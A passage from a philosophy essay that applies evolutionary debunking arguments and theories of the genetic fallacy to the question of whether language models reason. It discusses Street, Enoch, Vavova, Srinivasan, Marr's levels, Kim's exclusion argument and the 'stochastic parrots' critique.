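*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether morality is a product of natural selection at all, and finds reasons to doubt the particular hypotheses of Street and Joyce. If those hypotheses are wrong, the causal premise lacks support. Kahane's reply to part of this is that the debunker doesn't need any particular evolutionary story, only that some such story is likely. If moral dispositions arose by genetic drift, which is chance variation in a population, that would be worse for moral beliefs, because drift is even more like tossing a coin than selection is.

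The answer doesn't help if the dispositions came from culture, or from people thinking things through. Moral views differ widely between and within cultures, so Kahane thinks it extremely implausible that each has a straightforward evolutionary explanation. If evolution influenced some beliefs more than others, people should lose confidence in each belief in proportion to that influence. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* adds that if there are moral truths and people sometimes recognise them, an explanation of moral beliefs in terms of genes and upbringing will be incomplete, as it would be for a competent mathematician's beliefs. A debunker denies that anyone has shown that people recognise moral truths.

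A realist can also accept the second horn of Street's dilemma. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation between moral attitudes and moral facts fail, so natural selection could have favoured attitudes that track those facts.

### Third factors

The most discussed reply accepts the whole evolutionary story and denies that a realist needs tracking. David Enoch made it in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010), using this chain of steps:

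1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs about value lead them to do what helps them survive.
3. So natural selection tends to push creatures towards believing that things which promote survival are good.
4. By step 1, such things often are good.
5. So beliefs that natural selection has shaped tend to be true.

A third factor, survival, connects the beliefs to the truths, although the truths neither cause the beliefs nor depend on them. Many of the beliefs are true because survival is good, and people hold them because natural selection favours survival. Erik Wielenberg gave a similar account in *On the Evolutionary Debunking of Morality* (2010), with rights in place of survival. He supposes that any creature with certain mental abilities has rights. A creature needs those abilities to believe that it has rights, so any creature that believes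 this is correct.

Debunkers object that step 1 is the sort of belief that natural selection would have given us whether or not it was true. The person who took the pill could reason, "Napoleon lost. The pill made me believe that he lost. So the pill gave me a true belief." Every step is correct, but this reasoning shouldn't reassure anyone. Street made this objection in 2008 in a reply to another critic, David Copp.

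Defenders of third-factor accounts answer that everyone has to argue in a circle somewhere. We learned what we know about eyes and light by looking, so any proof that eyesight is reliable also relies on eyesight. The debunker can reply that eyesight is different because we can't explain why it was useful without mentioning real fires and predators. Third-factor accounts do show that moral realism is consistent with evolution, but it is less clear that they give someone who doubts their moral beliefs a reason to trust those beliefs again.

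### How far the doubt spreads

Some philosophers use debunking arguments to settle disputes within ethics. Many people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push someone in front of it to save five. Joshua Greene suggests that we recoil from pushing because our ancestors lived with hand-to-hand violence, and Peter Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing is a million years old or two hundred years old. They think this favours utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the greatest total well-being.

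Kahane replies that the argument undermines more than Greene and Singer intend. Natural selection also explains why people care about others, so an egoist could use the same argument against altruism. It also explains why people care about themselves and why they think pain is bad, a belief utilitarians can hardly do without. Singer holds that impartial concern for everyone is not adaptive and so escapes the argument. Kahane compares extending concern in this way to telling a man who counts the blades of grass in his garden that his own grass is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, extending the count to the whole world doesn't help.

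*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a set of notes for a Harvard philosophy class, describes a common response to Street. The response is that her argument would also count against realism about reasons for *belief*, and that it is hard to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street says in a note that she thinks the dilemma does extend to reasons for belief.

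Alvin Plantinga takes the debunking argument furthest. As McBrayer summarises him, any belief that traces back to a mind shaped by unguided natural selection is called into question, including the belief in unguided natural selection. Plantinga offers this as an argument against naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. One objection is that a creature with false beliefs about tigers won't survive long. Plantinga replies that selection acts on behaviour, and that false beliefs can produce the right behaviour when combined with odd enough desires. His character Paul wants to be eaten by a tiger, but always runs from the one he sees because he thinks a different tiger is more likely to eat him. This combination protects Paul from tigers, but he would need other lucky combinations for rivers, snakes and falling rocks, whereas a general ability to see what is there would help with all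 of these dangers.

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), Katia Vavova turns the worry that debunking spreads to other beliefs into a dilemma for debunkers. To show that natural selection led us away from the moral truth, a debunker needs some idea of what that truth is. If we must first set aside every moral belief, we can't tell whether selection led us toward the truth or away from it. If we may keep some, we can use them to check the rest. A debunker could say instead that we have no independent reason to think ourselves reliable about morality. But the same is true of our senses and our logic, and evolution then plays no part in the argument. Her dilemma is a strong objection to the claim that evolution makes all our moral beliefs probably false, but a weaker objection to debunking only a few of them.

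### Morality or moral realism

The epistemic premise is that natural selection does not track truths about value. Kahane points out that this assumes objectivism, by which he means the view that such truths exist independently of our attitudes. Someone who thinks that values come from human concerns can accept the whole evolutionary story without worry, because on that view there are no independent truths that those concerns could fail to match. So the argument threatens objectivism much more than it threatens the belief that burning cats is wrong.

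The philosophers disagree about what to give up. Joyce thinks that moral claims purport to describe independent requirements, and he gives up moral beliefs rather than that account of their meaning, while Street keeps most of the beliefs and gives up realism. Kahane warns that if all claims about value, including claims about reasons for action, purport to describe independent truths, then the argument leaves us without justified beliefs about reasons to do anything, even to adopt Joyce's useful fiction.

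Recent work has tried to find forms of realism that avoid the dilemma. *Reason monolithism* (2023) examines the view of T. M. Scanlon, who holds that ethics, like mathematics, has its own standards of truth and needs no causal contact with its facts. The paper accepts that Scanlon's view avoids Street's version of the dilemma, since it doesn't rely on tracking, but argues that the view faces another version. In *Knowledge Versus Understanding*, Eleonora Severini instead accepts that evolution undermines moral knowledge and proposes to define moral progress as growing understanding.

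### Evolution and training

Training shapes a language model somewhat as natural selection shapes a species. Both are automatic processes that favour some outcomes over others, regardless of how the system achieves them. The comparison can support two different arguments, depending on whether the model's answer (such as 81 for 48 + 33) or our belief that the model reasons takes the place of the moral belief.

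| | Moral beliefs | The model's answers | Our belief that the model reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "I should return favours" | "48 + 33 = 81" | "This model works problems out" |
| Whose is it? | People's | The model's | Users' and researchers' |
| What explains it? | Natural selection | Training | The model's correct answers, which training produced |
| What does that process favour? | Reproduction | Text like the training text, and later answers that pass a check | Correct answers, however the model gets them |
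| Off-track premise | People would hold the belief even if it were false | The model would give the answer even if it were wrong | The model would give the same answers even if it did not reason |
| Support for that premise | Disputed | Weak for sums, stronger where common text is wrong | Depends on what heuristics can do and on what counts as reasoning |
| If the argument works | The belief is unjustified, at least if realism is true | The answer is no reason to believe that the sum is 81 | The modest conclusion: the answers are no reason to think that the model reasons |

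A system can succeed in one of the last two columns and fail in the other. A pocket calculator's answers track the truth about sums, yet nobody credits it with reasoning. And a model could reason flawlessly from false statements in its training text and reach false answers.

### The model's answers

For sums, the off-track premise is weak. Joyce's point about arithmetic applies here too, because we can't explain why training favours 81 without mentioning that people who write out this sum mostly get it right. If the sum were 44 + 34, training would favour 78.

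Even fairly careless text would be enough, because arithmetic mistakes are spread over many wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 texts containing "48 + 33 =" continue with 81 and the other 40 are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer then appears 4 times, so 81 is fifteen times as common as any of them.

People who are wrong about swallowed chewing gum tend to give the same wrong answer, that it stays in the stomach for seven years. On questions like this, the popular mistake can be more common than the truth. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on 817 such questions. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models are several generations old, and developers now train models further to avoid such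 errors, but the study shows that a system trained mainly to continue text can repeat popular misconceptions.

"Off-track" is too mild a term for some of these cases. McBrayer complains that writers use it without separating processes that have no connection with the truth from processes that track falsehood. Suppose a model answers every yes-or-no question with the most common answer in its training text. On a topic where that answer is right half the time, the model is no more reliable than a coin toss. Where that answer is wrong 80% of the time, the model's "yes" is a reason to believe "no", so the origin of the answer is a rebutting defeater as well as an undercutting one.

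A better example of an off-track answer is Claude's mistaken claim that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. Written explanations of addition describe the school method, so training would favour that explanation whatever happened inside the network. Models' opinions on moral questions may be vulnerable in the same way. They come largely from what people have written, so if Street is right about natural selection, the problem with people's moral beliefs extends to the models' opinions.

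### Our belief about the model

Pointing out that developers trained a model to succeed is not enough to debunk the belief that it reasons. Street gives two conditions for extending her argument to causes other than evolution. The cause must influence the belief so extensively that sceptical conclusions would follow if the influence were distorting, and there must be a better scientific explanation than the claim that this influence tracks the truth.

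Here, the first condition amounts to the evidence premise. The second involves a choice between two explanations, like the choice between Street's two accounts of value. The counterpart of the tracking account is that the model gives right answers because it reasons. The counterpart of the adaptive link account is that training built up heuristics linking patterns in the question to answers that fit. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found could be the better explanation for short sums in small open models, but nobody has traced any that would better explain OpenAI's geometry proof.

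Even if a debunker shows that heuristics produce a model's answers, those heuristics may simply be how the model reasons. Kahane's point about objectivism also has a counterpart here. If "the model reasons" means only that it reliably solves new problems of certain kinds, there is little beyond its performance for us to be wrong about, so the debunking argument cannot begin. The debunker has to treat reasoning as a further fact about how the model produces its answers, and specify that fact.

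Someone who believes that models reason can borrow the third-factor reply. Training rewards correct answers, and on sufficiently varied problems an ability to infer may be the easiest way to get them. Training would then produce both the correct answers and the reasoning that people see in them. The claim that inference is the easiest way could, like step 1 of Enoch's argument, assume what is in dispute. But researchers can test this claim, unlike Enoch's, without first settling the dispute, for example by tracing whether a network trained on more varied problems develops one general procedure or a longer list of rules.

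The doubt can spread with language models as well. If we should doubt a model's answers as evidence of reasoning because training rewarded them regardless of method, we should also doubt a pupil's, because examiners give marks for right answers and most pupils practise on past papers. Teachers usually still think they know something about what their pupils can do. They set a new question, ask for an explanation, and lose confidence in a pupil when they find something specific, such as a leaked paper.

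## Debunking a belief by showing where it came from

If an exam paper leaked, teachers are right to take that into account when they judge a pupil's marks. Logicians also have a point when they warn in textbooks against judging a belief by its source, a mistake they call the genetic fallacy. The difficulty is to say which facts about a belief's origin bear on whether to keep it.

### The genetic fallacy

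The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel introduced the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934 for two mistakes. One is to assume that whatever is logically simpler must have come first in history, as eighteenth-century writers did when they deduced how "primitive" people must have invented language or government. The other, closer to the term's current meaning, is to substitute the history of an idea for an analysis of it.

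In a 1938 book, Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between the context of discovery, which covers how someone arrived at a theory, and the context of justification, which covers whether there is good reason to accept it. Srinivasan (2019, *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*) reports that Reichenbach appears to have been responding to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. He wrote the book in Istanbul, where he had fled in 1933 after losing his post in Berlin. The Nazis' inference was a fallacy because a physicist's ancestry has no bearing on whether a theory fits the measurements.

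Queloz (2021), in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, argues that the genetic fallacy lies in drawing conclusions from *irrelevant* facts about an origin, and that such facts can be relevant in two ways. First, some practices are supposed to have authority because of how they began. For example, a law binds people because a parliament passed it, so it loses its authority if the vote turns out never to have happened. Second, the process that produced something can give people a reason to keep it or drop it, whatever authority it is supposed to have.

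Very occasionally, a belief's origin settles whether the belief is true. Srinivasan's example is a belief from an all-knowing deity who always tells the truth, or always lies. Ordinary sources are much less consistent, so learning where a belief came from usually gives at most an undercutting defeater.

### Genealogies that undermine and genealogies that vindicate

In philosophy, a genealogy is an account of how people came to have a belief, value or concept. One of the oldest is by Xenophanes, who lived before Socrates. He remarked that the Greeks imagined gods with human bodies, voices and clothes, and that if horses and cattle could paint, horses would paint gods like horses and cattle would paint gods like cattle. The gods might still look human, but the Greeks would have believed this even if it were false, which seems to make their belief less justified.

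The best-known modern genealogies are also critical. In 1887 Friedrich Nietzsche traced the Christian praise of humility to weak people's resentment of the strong. In 1927 Sigmund Freud traced religious belief to the wish for a protecting father. He called religious beliefs illusions, meaning that wishes produce them, and he allowed that an illusion can be true. Srinivasan thinks Nietzsche also wanted to reveal what moral ideas do to the people who live by them, so asking only whether such genealogies leave a belief justified misses much of his purpose.

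Bernard Williams pointed out that a genealogy can also be "vindicatory", meaning that it strengthens people's confidence in what it explains. His main example was truthfulness. People who live together need to pool information, so they need one another to be accurate and sincere. Each would sometimes gain by lying or by not bothering to check, so the pool stays reliable only if they value the truth for its own sake. Someone who learns this has a reason to go on valuing truthfulness.

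Queloz adds a kind of genealogy that gives no reason for or against a practice. For example, which side of the road someone drives on depends on where they learned to drive, and that is no criticism of their driving. He also notes that the needs behind a practice may vindicate it only where those needs exist. If people extend the practice to a new setting, they have to check whether it still serves its purpose there. This check is important when people infer reasoning from a language model's right answers.

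### A belief caused by a virus

Philosophers have proposed several principles to explain why learning about a belief's origin can undermine it. A psychology paper, *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"*, gives an example for testing them. Suppose Lena believes that exposure to sunlight is extremely dangerous, and then learns that she has a virus that makes its hosts believe this. Almost everyone would agree that she should be less sure.

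One explanation is that Lena's belief is insensitive, which means that she would hold it even if it were false. Robert Nozick made sensitivity a condition for knowledge in 1981. Lena's belief doesn't meet this condition, since the virus would have made her just as afraid of sunlight if sunlight were harmless. But some reasonable beliefs don't meet it either. Lena's healthy neighbour believes that no virus has tampered with his opinions. If one had, he would still believe this, because the infection has no noticeable symptoms. His belief is insensitive, yet he doesn't need to give it up unless he has some reason to think he might be infected, such as news of an outbreak on his street.

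Another explanation is that Lena's belief is unsafe, meaning that the way she formed it could easily have led her to a false belief. Srinivasan's examples of unsafe methods include brainwashing, hallucinogenic drugs and wishful thinking. If the virus has other strains that make people terrified of milk or staircases, Lena could easily have caught one of those, so her method is unsafe. But suppose there is only one strain and sunlight really is extremely dangerous. Sunlight could not easily have been harmless, since that would take a different sun or different skin. The virus therefore could not easily have led her to a false belief, so her belief is safe. Yet it seems she should still give it up once she hears about the virus.

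Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke's principle deals better with that case. It requires people to suspend a belief if they think it has no explanatory connection with the facts it is about. The danger of sunlight plays no part in how the virus works, and Lena's fear does not make sunlight dangerous, so she has to suspend her belief however many strains there are. The connection can be indirect. Tomorrow's sunrise cannot cause anyone's belief in it today, but the Earth's rotation explains both the sunrise and the belief.

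Tracing a belief's history further back can reveal a connection to the facts that seemed to be missing. Suppose the virus evolved in a desert where the sun often killed people, and frightened hosts stayed indoors, lived longer and infected more people. The danger of the desert sun would then help to explain why the virus causes this fear, and the fear would be some evidence of danger, at least for someone who lives in that desert. The virus is the immediate cause of Lena's fear in both stories, so knowing the immediate cause of a belief is sometimes not enough to judge it.

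Katia Vavova's principle, which makes no special mention of explanation, is that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think themselves mistaken. That reason must be independent of the belief and of the thinking behind it. Lena has such a reason, because a virus doesn't respond to evidence about radiation, and few of the everyday things that a virus might make people fear are extremely dangerous. If one in a hundred is, she should lower her confidence to about 1%, then adjust for whatever else she knows, such as that people get sunburnt.

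This principle also explains why the healthy neighbour may keep his belief, since he has no independent reason to think he is infected. It applies even when a belief's origin is not at issue. If a dermatologist Lena trusts tells her she is wrong about sunlight, she should become less confident for the same reason.

### "You just believe that because"

If Vavova is right, a belief's origin matters only as one more piece of evidence about whether the person is mistaken. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubts that a remark of that form adds anything by itself. He begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. His memory is part of what causes his belief, but it is also his ground for it, so "You just believe that because you remember his name" would be an odd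 criticism.

The criticism "You just believe that because your parents did" depends on the word "just", which implies that the cause of the belief is not also a good reason to hold it. A critic who can show this has a real objection, which would be as good without any mention of the belief's origins. Otherwise, the critic has only described how the belief came about. The person criticized may still be right to worry, but perhaps because of something they already knew, that other people's parents were equally confident of the opposite.

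Srinivasan is as pessimistic as White about finding a general principle that turns a belief's origin into a reason to deny that it is knowledge. She thinks safety is the critic's best hope, but that it fails because the critic and the believer will describe the believer's method differently. She imagines a critic who says she holds her feminist beliefs only because she had a left-wing education. The critic takes her method to be believing whatever her political upbringing taught her, which could easily have led her to false beliefs. She would reply that her method is to reflect on women's experiences, including her own, with the help of feminist theory. The critic will say this reply assumes that feminist theory is right. But the critic's description is no more neutral, since it assumes that her reflection has no influence on what she believes.

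Srinivasan also thinks that such critics risk undermining themselves. She observes that people are much more likely to believe that knowledge requires safety if they studied philosophy at Oxford in recent years. If a contingent origin disqualifies moral beliefs, it seems to disqualify this belief too.

Srinivasan still thinks the origins of beliefs matter. Someone who accepts that a different upbringing would have given them opposite convictions, yet claims to know that their own are true, has to think they were lucky in their upbringing. She calls this genealogical luck. The critic can't prove that they were unlucky, but many people will be uncomfortable relying on having been lucky.

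### The observer who judges by answers

Suppose Omar believes that a language model reasons, and his only ground is that it gets sums and logic puzzles right. He would have believed the same of any program that gave the same answers, even one that looked them all up in an enormous table. His belief is therefore insensitive to the mechanism that produces the answers. When Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics behind simple sums, they gave people a reason to worry about this insensitivity, which was there before anyone traced a circuit.

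Omar might reply that his belief was sensitive, because a model that did not reason would have failed the puzzles and he would not have come to believe that it reasoned. Teachers trust exam marks on similar grounds, since pupils who can't add usually get sums wrong. The table of answers is a weak objection to Omar, since it shows only that someone can imagine right answers without reasoning. Like the healthy neighbour, he can ignore a possibility that he has no reason to take seriously. A circuit found in a real model does give him a reason, much as an outbreak on his street would.

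It has that effect only if the displacement premise is true. Korman and Locke's principle supports the same conclusion. If the model reasons, its reasoning explains its answers, and its answers explain Omar's belief. That connection is as good as the one between a pupil's skill and the teacher's opinion of it. Finding heuristics in the process that produces the answers breaks the connection only if reasoning can't consist of heuristics.

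Judging whether Omar's belief is safe raises Srinivasan's difficulty about how to describe his method. A debunker may say that he attributes reasoning to anything that answers fluently, which is plainly unsafe because very simple programs have fooled people. Omar may say that he attributes reasoning to systems that solve new and varied problems whose solutions others have checked. Whether that method could easily mislead him depends on whether a model could solve such problems by heuristics, without reasoning, which is what he and the debunker disagree about.

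Vavova's principle gives the debunker something more definite. People have wrongly inferred understanding from right answers before, with Clever Hans and with the language systems that failed the entailment test named after him. This record is independent of any opinion about Omar's model. But it consists of cases where someone looked for a cue and found one, while the many cases where right answers did come from understanding get little attention. So it would be hard to turn this record into a percentage by which Omar should lower his confidence.

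Queloz's point about new settings is a further reason for caution. Right answers to unfamiliar problems are good evidence of reasoning in people because people have few other ways of getting them. A pupil sees perhaps a few thousand practice questions and forgets most of them. A language model learns from far more text and retains much of it, so it has more ways of getting right answers. A practice that people developed for judging one another therefore does not automatically carry over to models. This is a reason to check the model by other means as well, without assuming what those checks would find.

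### Why people see minds in text, and why they deny them

Omar at least has a ground for his belief. A blunter debunking argument is that people credit models with minds because humans readily see minds in anything that talks. The evidence for this tendency goes back to ELIZA, a simple chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, which could give some users the impression that it understood them. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and sought a lawyer for it. Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) recounts his case and two surveys. In one, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked people how probable it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and about two thirds gave an answer above zero, a group that would include someone who answered 1%. In the other, which surveyed more than 3,000 people in seventy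 countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious.

The second survey also asked about the reasons for these judgements. People seemed to be moved less by expressions of sympathy than by signs of adaptation, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question. In conversations between people, these signs usually do come from a mind. But developers can now build them in deliberately, and Shevlin stresses that people's readiness to see minds in chatbots owes much to such design decisions. ChatGPT was not a major advance on earlier models in raw ability, but its developers had trained it for conversation and released it to the public. Like the pupil who always ticks the third box, an observer who relies on tone is using a shortcut, because the tone of an answer has no bearing on whether the model inferred it.

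But these figures concern consciousness, and people can doubt that a chatbot feels anything while believing that it can work out a timetable. The tendency also doesn't adequately explain why some people make the strongest claims for models' reasoning. The mathematicians who checked OpenAI's geometry proof had to follow each step, and a friendly tone would not have led them to accept an invalid proof.

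Grzankowski and colleagues view the tendency more favorably. They connect it with the ordinary problem of how anyone knows that other people have minds, and quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. He argues that someone who had written to a pen-pal all their life would not need to see them to conclude that they had a mind, and that it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues think that, without some special reason to distrust appearances, only "chauvinism" would lead people to deny such a correspondent a mind at the outset.

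The charge of chauvinism also begins to explain where the sceptics' belief comes from. People have long thought of reasoning as what sets them apart from animals and machines, and they may not want to share it. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe a more specific tendency to treat any substantive difference between how a model and a human solve a problem as proof that the model's way is not general. Anyone who dismissed the arithmetic heuristics merely because children don't add like that would be showing this tendency. Xenophanes' example of the horses applies to both sides. Believers may see their own thinking in a machine because it writes in their language, while sceptics may fail to recognise thinking that isn't done their way.

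Each genealogy may be true of some people, and both may be true of one person. Nobody knows how strong either tendency is, so we can't settle the dispute by assuming that they cancel out. The genealogies have most force against people who have only an impression, such as "it feels as if it's thinking" or "no machine could do that", and hardly any against someone who has offered evidence. Telling Nikankin and colleagues that they only want people to be special would not weaken the evidence from their ablation experiments.

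### "It was only trained to predict the next token"

Debunking arguments can also appeal to a model's own history. The classic statement is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It argues that text from a language model expresses no communicative intent and rests on no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with ...". On this view, readers who find meaning in such text are projecting their own understanding of language onto it. The argument therefore traces the origins of both the model and the reader's belief about it.

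Some things do depend on their history in this way. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the argument with a case by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and did not intend to depict him. Meaning may work like that, so a model without the right history might produce sentences that mean something only to their readers. It is less plausible that reasoning depends on history as much. Whether someone is now working out a sum seems to depend on what they are doing with the numbers, however strangely they learned to do it.

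Even for meaning, Grzankowski and colleagues find the argument incomplete in two places. First, a model trained on text may represent what speakers want, since people's words depend on their intentions and representing those intentions could help predict the words. Developers also train models with human feedback, typically by rewarding answers according to an estimate of what people would prefer, which makes the model more likely to pick up facts about people. Bender and her co-authors would have to show that it has not done so, which is hard to prove. Second, they would have to show that understanding requires a history of conversation, and cognitive scientists have no settled view on that.

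The argument against reasoning usually takes a shorter form, that a model doesn't reason because it was only trained to predict the next token. But some of those tokens complete syllogisms and sums, and Grzankowski and colleagues think this mixture of tasks is why the objective produces such versatile models. A model might still fail to learn to reason from these examples, but the objective doesn't entail that it can't.

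The argument is weak by Vavova's principle. A model's being trained to predict the next token would be a good independent reason to think that Omar is mistaken only if such training were more likely for a model that doesn't reason than for one that does. It isn't, since developers train weak and strong models alike this way. The argument also omits the later training that rewards correct answers. And a similar argument would show that people don't reason, because natural selection favoured whatever helped their ancestors to leave descendants, and reasoning was never the objective.

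A defender of the argument may answer that the training story predicts that models will fail when someone slightly rewords a problem. Researchers have seen such failures in tests of whether a model can work out that a character will look for an object where she left it, even though someone moved it while she was away. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the prediction comes instead from the hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns. Next-token training is compatible with that hypothesis, but also with the hypothesis that the model has a general ability to work out what others believe. If the model does fail on reworded problems, the failure is the evidence, and the training story adds little to it.

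The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this style of argument "justaism", after the claim that a model is "just a" next-token predictor. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that people who argue this way rarely specify which critical capacity the models lack, or show that the models lack it. As in White's title, the word "just" implies that prediction leaves no room for inference, but that claim still needs an argument.

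Pointing to a model's training does debunk one kind of evidence for reasoning. Models often write "Let me check that" or "It follows that", and observers may take such phrases as signs of reasoning. The training text is full of them, so a model would learn to write them whether or not it checked or inferred anything. If Omar relied only on these phrases, he would be in Lena's position.

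## Whether a mechanistic explanation displaces a psychological one

Debunkers often support the displacement premise by claiming that heuristics leave nothing for reasoning to explain. On this view, once we know which neurons raised the model's score for the answer 158, saying that it also worked out the sum seems to add nothing. But we don't usually reason this way about people. When a woman raises her hand at an auction, we can explain the movement by nerve signals and muscle fibres, or by her wish to buy a clock, and we don't take the first explanation to rule out the second.

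### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of how several explanations of one system fit together in his book *Vision* (1982). He distinguished three levels:

- The computational level covers what the system does and what that is for.
- The algorithmic level covers the steps by which it does this.
- The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

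*Three frameworks for AI mentality* illustrates Marr's three levels of explanation with the sense of temperature. Its purpose is to monitor whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold, which it does by comparing the activity of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors. The physical parts include nerves that run from the skin through the spinal cord to the brain. Marr used the example of bird flight, which *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) retells. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it, and these explanations are compatible.

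*Whither symbols* also warns against inferring one level of explanation from another. People whose behaviour agrees with logic may reach their conclusions by steps other than applying rules of inference. Similarly, a model that completes a syllogism may not have applied a rule.

Explanations usually conflict only when they are at the same level, because explanations at different levels answer different questions. For example, "she carried the 1" and "she rounded the numbers and matched the last digit" are competing accounts of how someone got 81 from 48 + 33, but both are compatible with "she added the numbers".

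### When two explanations compete

Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions that a debunking explanation must meet to make a mental one superfluous. It must compete with the mental explanation, so that accepting either means rejecting the other. It must also be the better of the two, for example because it assumes the existence of fewer things. They doubt that "it only multiplies matrices" competes with "it is reasoning". A debunker who thinks the two do compete must either accept that facts about neurons likewise debunk people's mental states or explain why mechanistic and mental explanations compete in models but not in people.

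In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) uses a low-level description of language models to argue that they do not reason. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns a probability to each possible next token for every text up to some length. He argues that answers that look reasoned reflect statistical regularities the model learned, so models are "statistical pattern matchers" and not "genuine reasoners". The description is correct, but it covers only which outputs follow which inputs. A program that applied the school method of addition to every sum within its length limit would also be a Markov kernel, with a probability of 1 for each correct digit. So being a Markov kernel does not by itself rule out reasoning.

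Højer also proposes two more direct measurements: how much a model's probabilities change when someone rewrites a problem without altering its logic, and how far the probability of a valid conclusion falls short of 1. A model that did badly on both would be a poor reasoner on most definitions. But Højer holds that even good results would show only that the kernel is stable, and here he assumes that the low-level description excludes reasoning.

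The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found are more specific than a Markov kernel and belong to Marr's algorithmic level, so they compete with other accounts at that level, such as the claim that the model subtracts by the school method. Whether they also compete with the claim that the model reasons depends on what "reasons" means. They may be how the model reasons if reasoning is reaching an answer by steps that respect what makes it right, but they are a rival explanation if reasoning is applying explicit rules one at a time.

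### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that mental and physical causes do compete, even though they belong to different levels. Applied to the woman at the auction, his exclusion argument runs as follows:

1. Her wish to buy the clock depends on the state of her brain but is not identical with it.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so activity in her nervous system is enough to raise her hand.
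3. Events do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets hit the heart at once.
4. So her wish does nothing to raise her hand.

Someone could argue that a model's computer chips are enough to produce its answer, so its reasoning does nothing, just as the nervous system is enough to produce an action, so the wish behind it does nothing. But the same argument applies to a mathematician, whose reasoning would then do nothing to produce her proofs. If nobody's reasoning ever produces an answer, the argument shows nothing specific to models. As Grzankowski and colleagues note, many philosophers would rather accept that actions regularly have two sufficient causes than that wishes do nothing to cause them. They quote Jerry Fodor, who wrote that if his wanting something isn't what makes him reach for it, nearly all his beliefs are false and "it's the end of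 the world".

Kim used the argument to challenge step 1, not to deny that thought exists. He held that we can identify states such as beliefs and intentions with whatever physical states play the right causal role, though he thought that the felt quality of experience resists this treatment. On this view, the woman's wish raises her hand because the wish is a state of her brain. Similarly, a model could still be reasoning if some state of its circuit played the role of reasoning, and finding the circuit would then be a step towards finding the reasoning.

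The exclusion argument also undermines the debunker's own mechanism premise. "This neuron raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180" is a description several levels above the electrical currents in a processor, and the currents are enough to produce the output. If lower-level causes exclude higher-level ones, the heuristics cause nothing either, and the mechanism premise is false. Ned Block raised a general version of this worry in 2003, that all causal power would drain down to the lowest level of physics, if there is one. Kim answered that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack, as a ten-kilogram table does. A debunker can use this answer to defend heuristics as causes, but then a believer can use it to defend reasoning, since a whole circuit also does things that none of its neurons can do alone.

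### The chess program and the man in the cabinet

Suppose a chess program castles, and a spectator says it is defending its king. A programmer opens the code and finds that the program searches possible moves and subtracts points from positions where the king is exposed. This explains how the program defends its king, and the spectator was right. The spectator's description is still useful, because someone who has never seen the code can use it to predict that the program will be slow to advance the pawns in front of the king.

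In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited the Turk, a mechanical figure that seemed to play chess but was controlled by a human player hidden in its cabinet. Anyone who discovered the player had to stop saying that the machine was defending its king, however good the moves were. The new explanation is also psychological, since it refers to the player's plans and intentions. It displaces the original because it attributes the reasoning to someone else, as Pfungst's explanation of Clever Hans did.

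A chatbot's reports of its own feelings may be a similar case, with the people who wrote its training text in roughly the position of the man in the cabinet. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* rejects the argument that an account of a model's calculations rules out mental states, but takes more seriously the point that models learned to talk about feelings from people who had them. If the model's reports were also true, that would be a coincidence that needed explaining.

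A mechanistic explanation can also displace a psychological one by showing that a model left out a step, as when it skips from the Eiffel Tower to Paris without going through France, or that it responded to something irrelevant, as when a base model concludes whatever goes with the name that occurs only once. *Three frameworks* describes another possibility, using the example of people with aphantasia, who report little or no mental imagery. They can still do tasks that require rotating an object in the mind, though more slowly and more accurately than other people. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of it, because "mental imagery" refers to a particular way of doing such tasks as well as to success at them. Words differ in whether they imply a particular method. Aeroplanes fly although they don't flap their wings, but few English speakers would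 say that a submarine swims.

These cases suggest that an account of a mechanism displaces the claim that a system reasoned its way to an answer if it shows at least one of the following:

1. Outside source: someone or something else did the work that the claim credits to the system.
2. Missing step: the claim requires an intermediate step that nothing in the system carries out.
3. Wrong dependence: the answer depends on features that have no bearing on whether it is right, or ignores features that do.
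4. Wrong kind of process: "reasoning" is like "swimming", and this process isn't of the kind that the word requires.

An account that shows none of these explains how the system reasoned.

### When a step is really there

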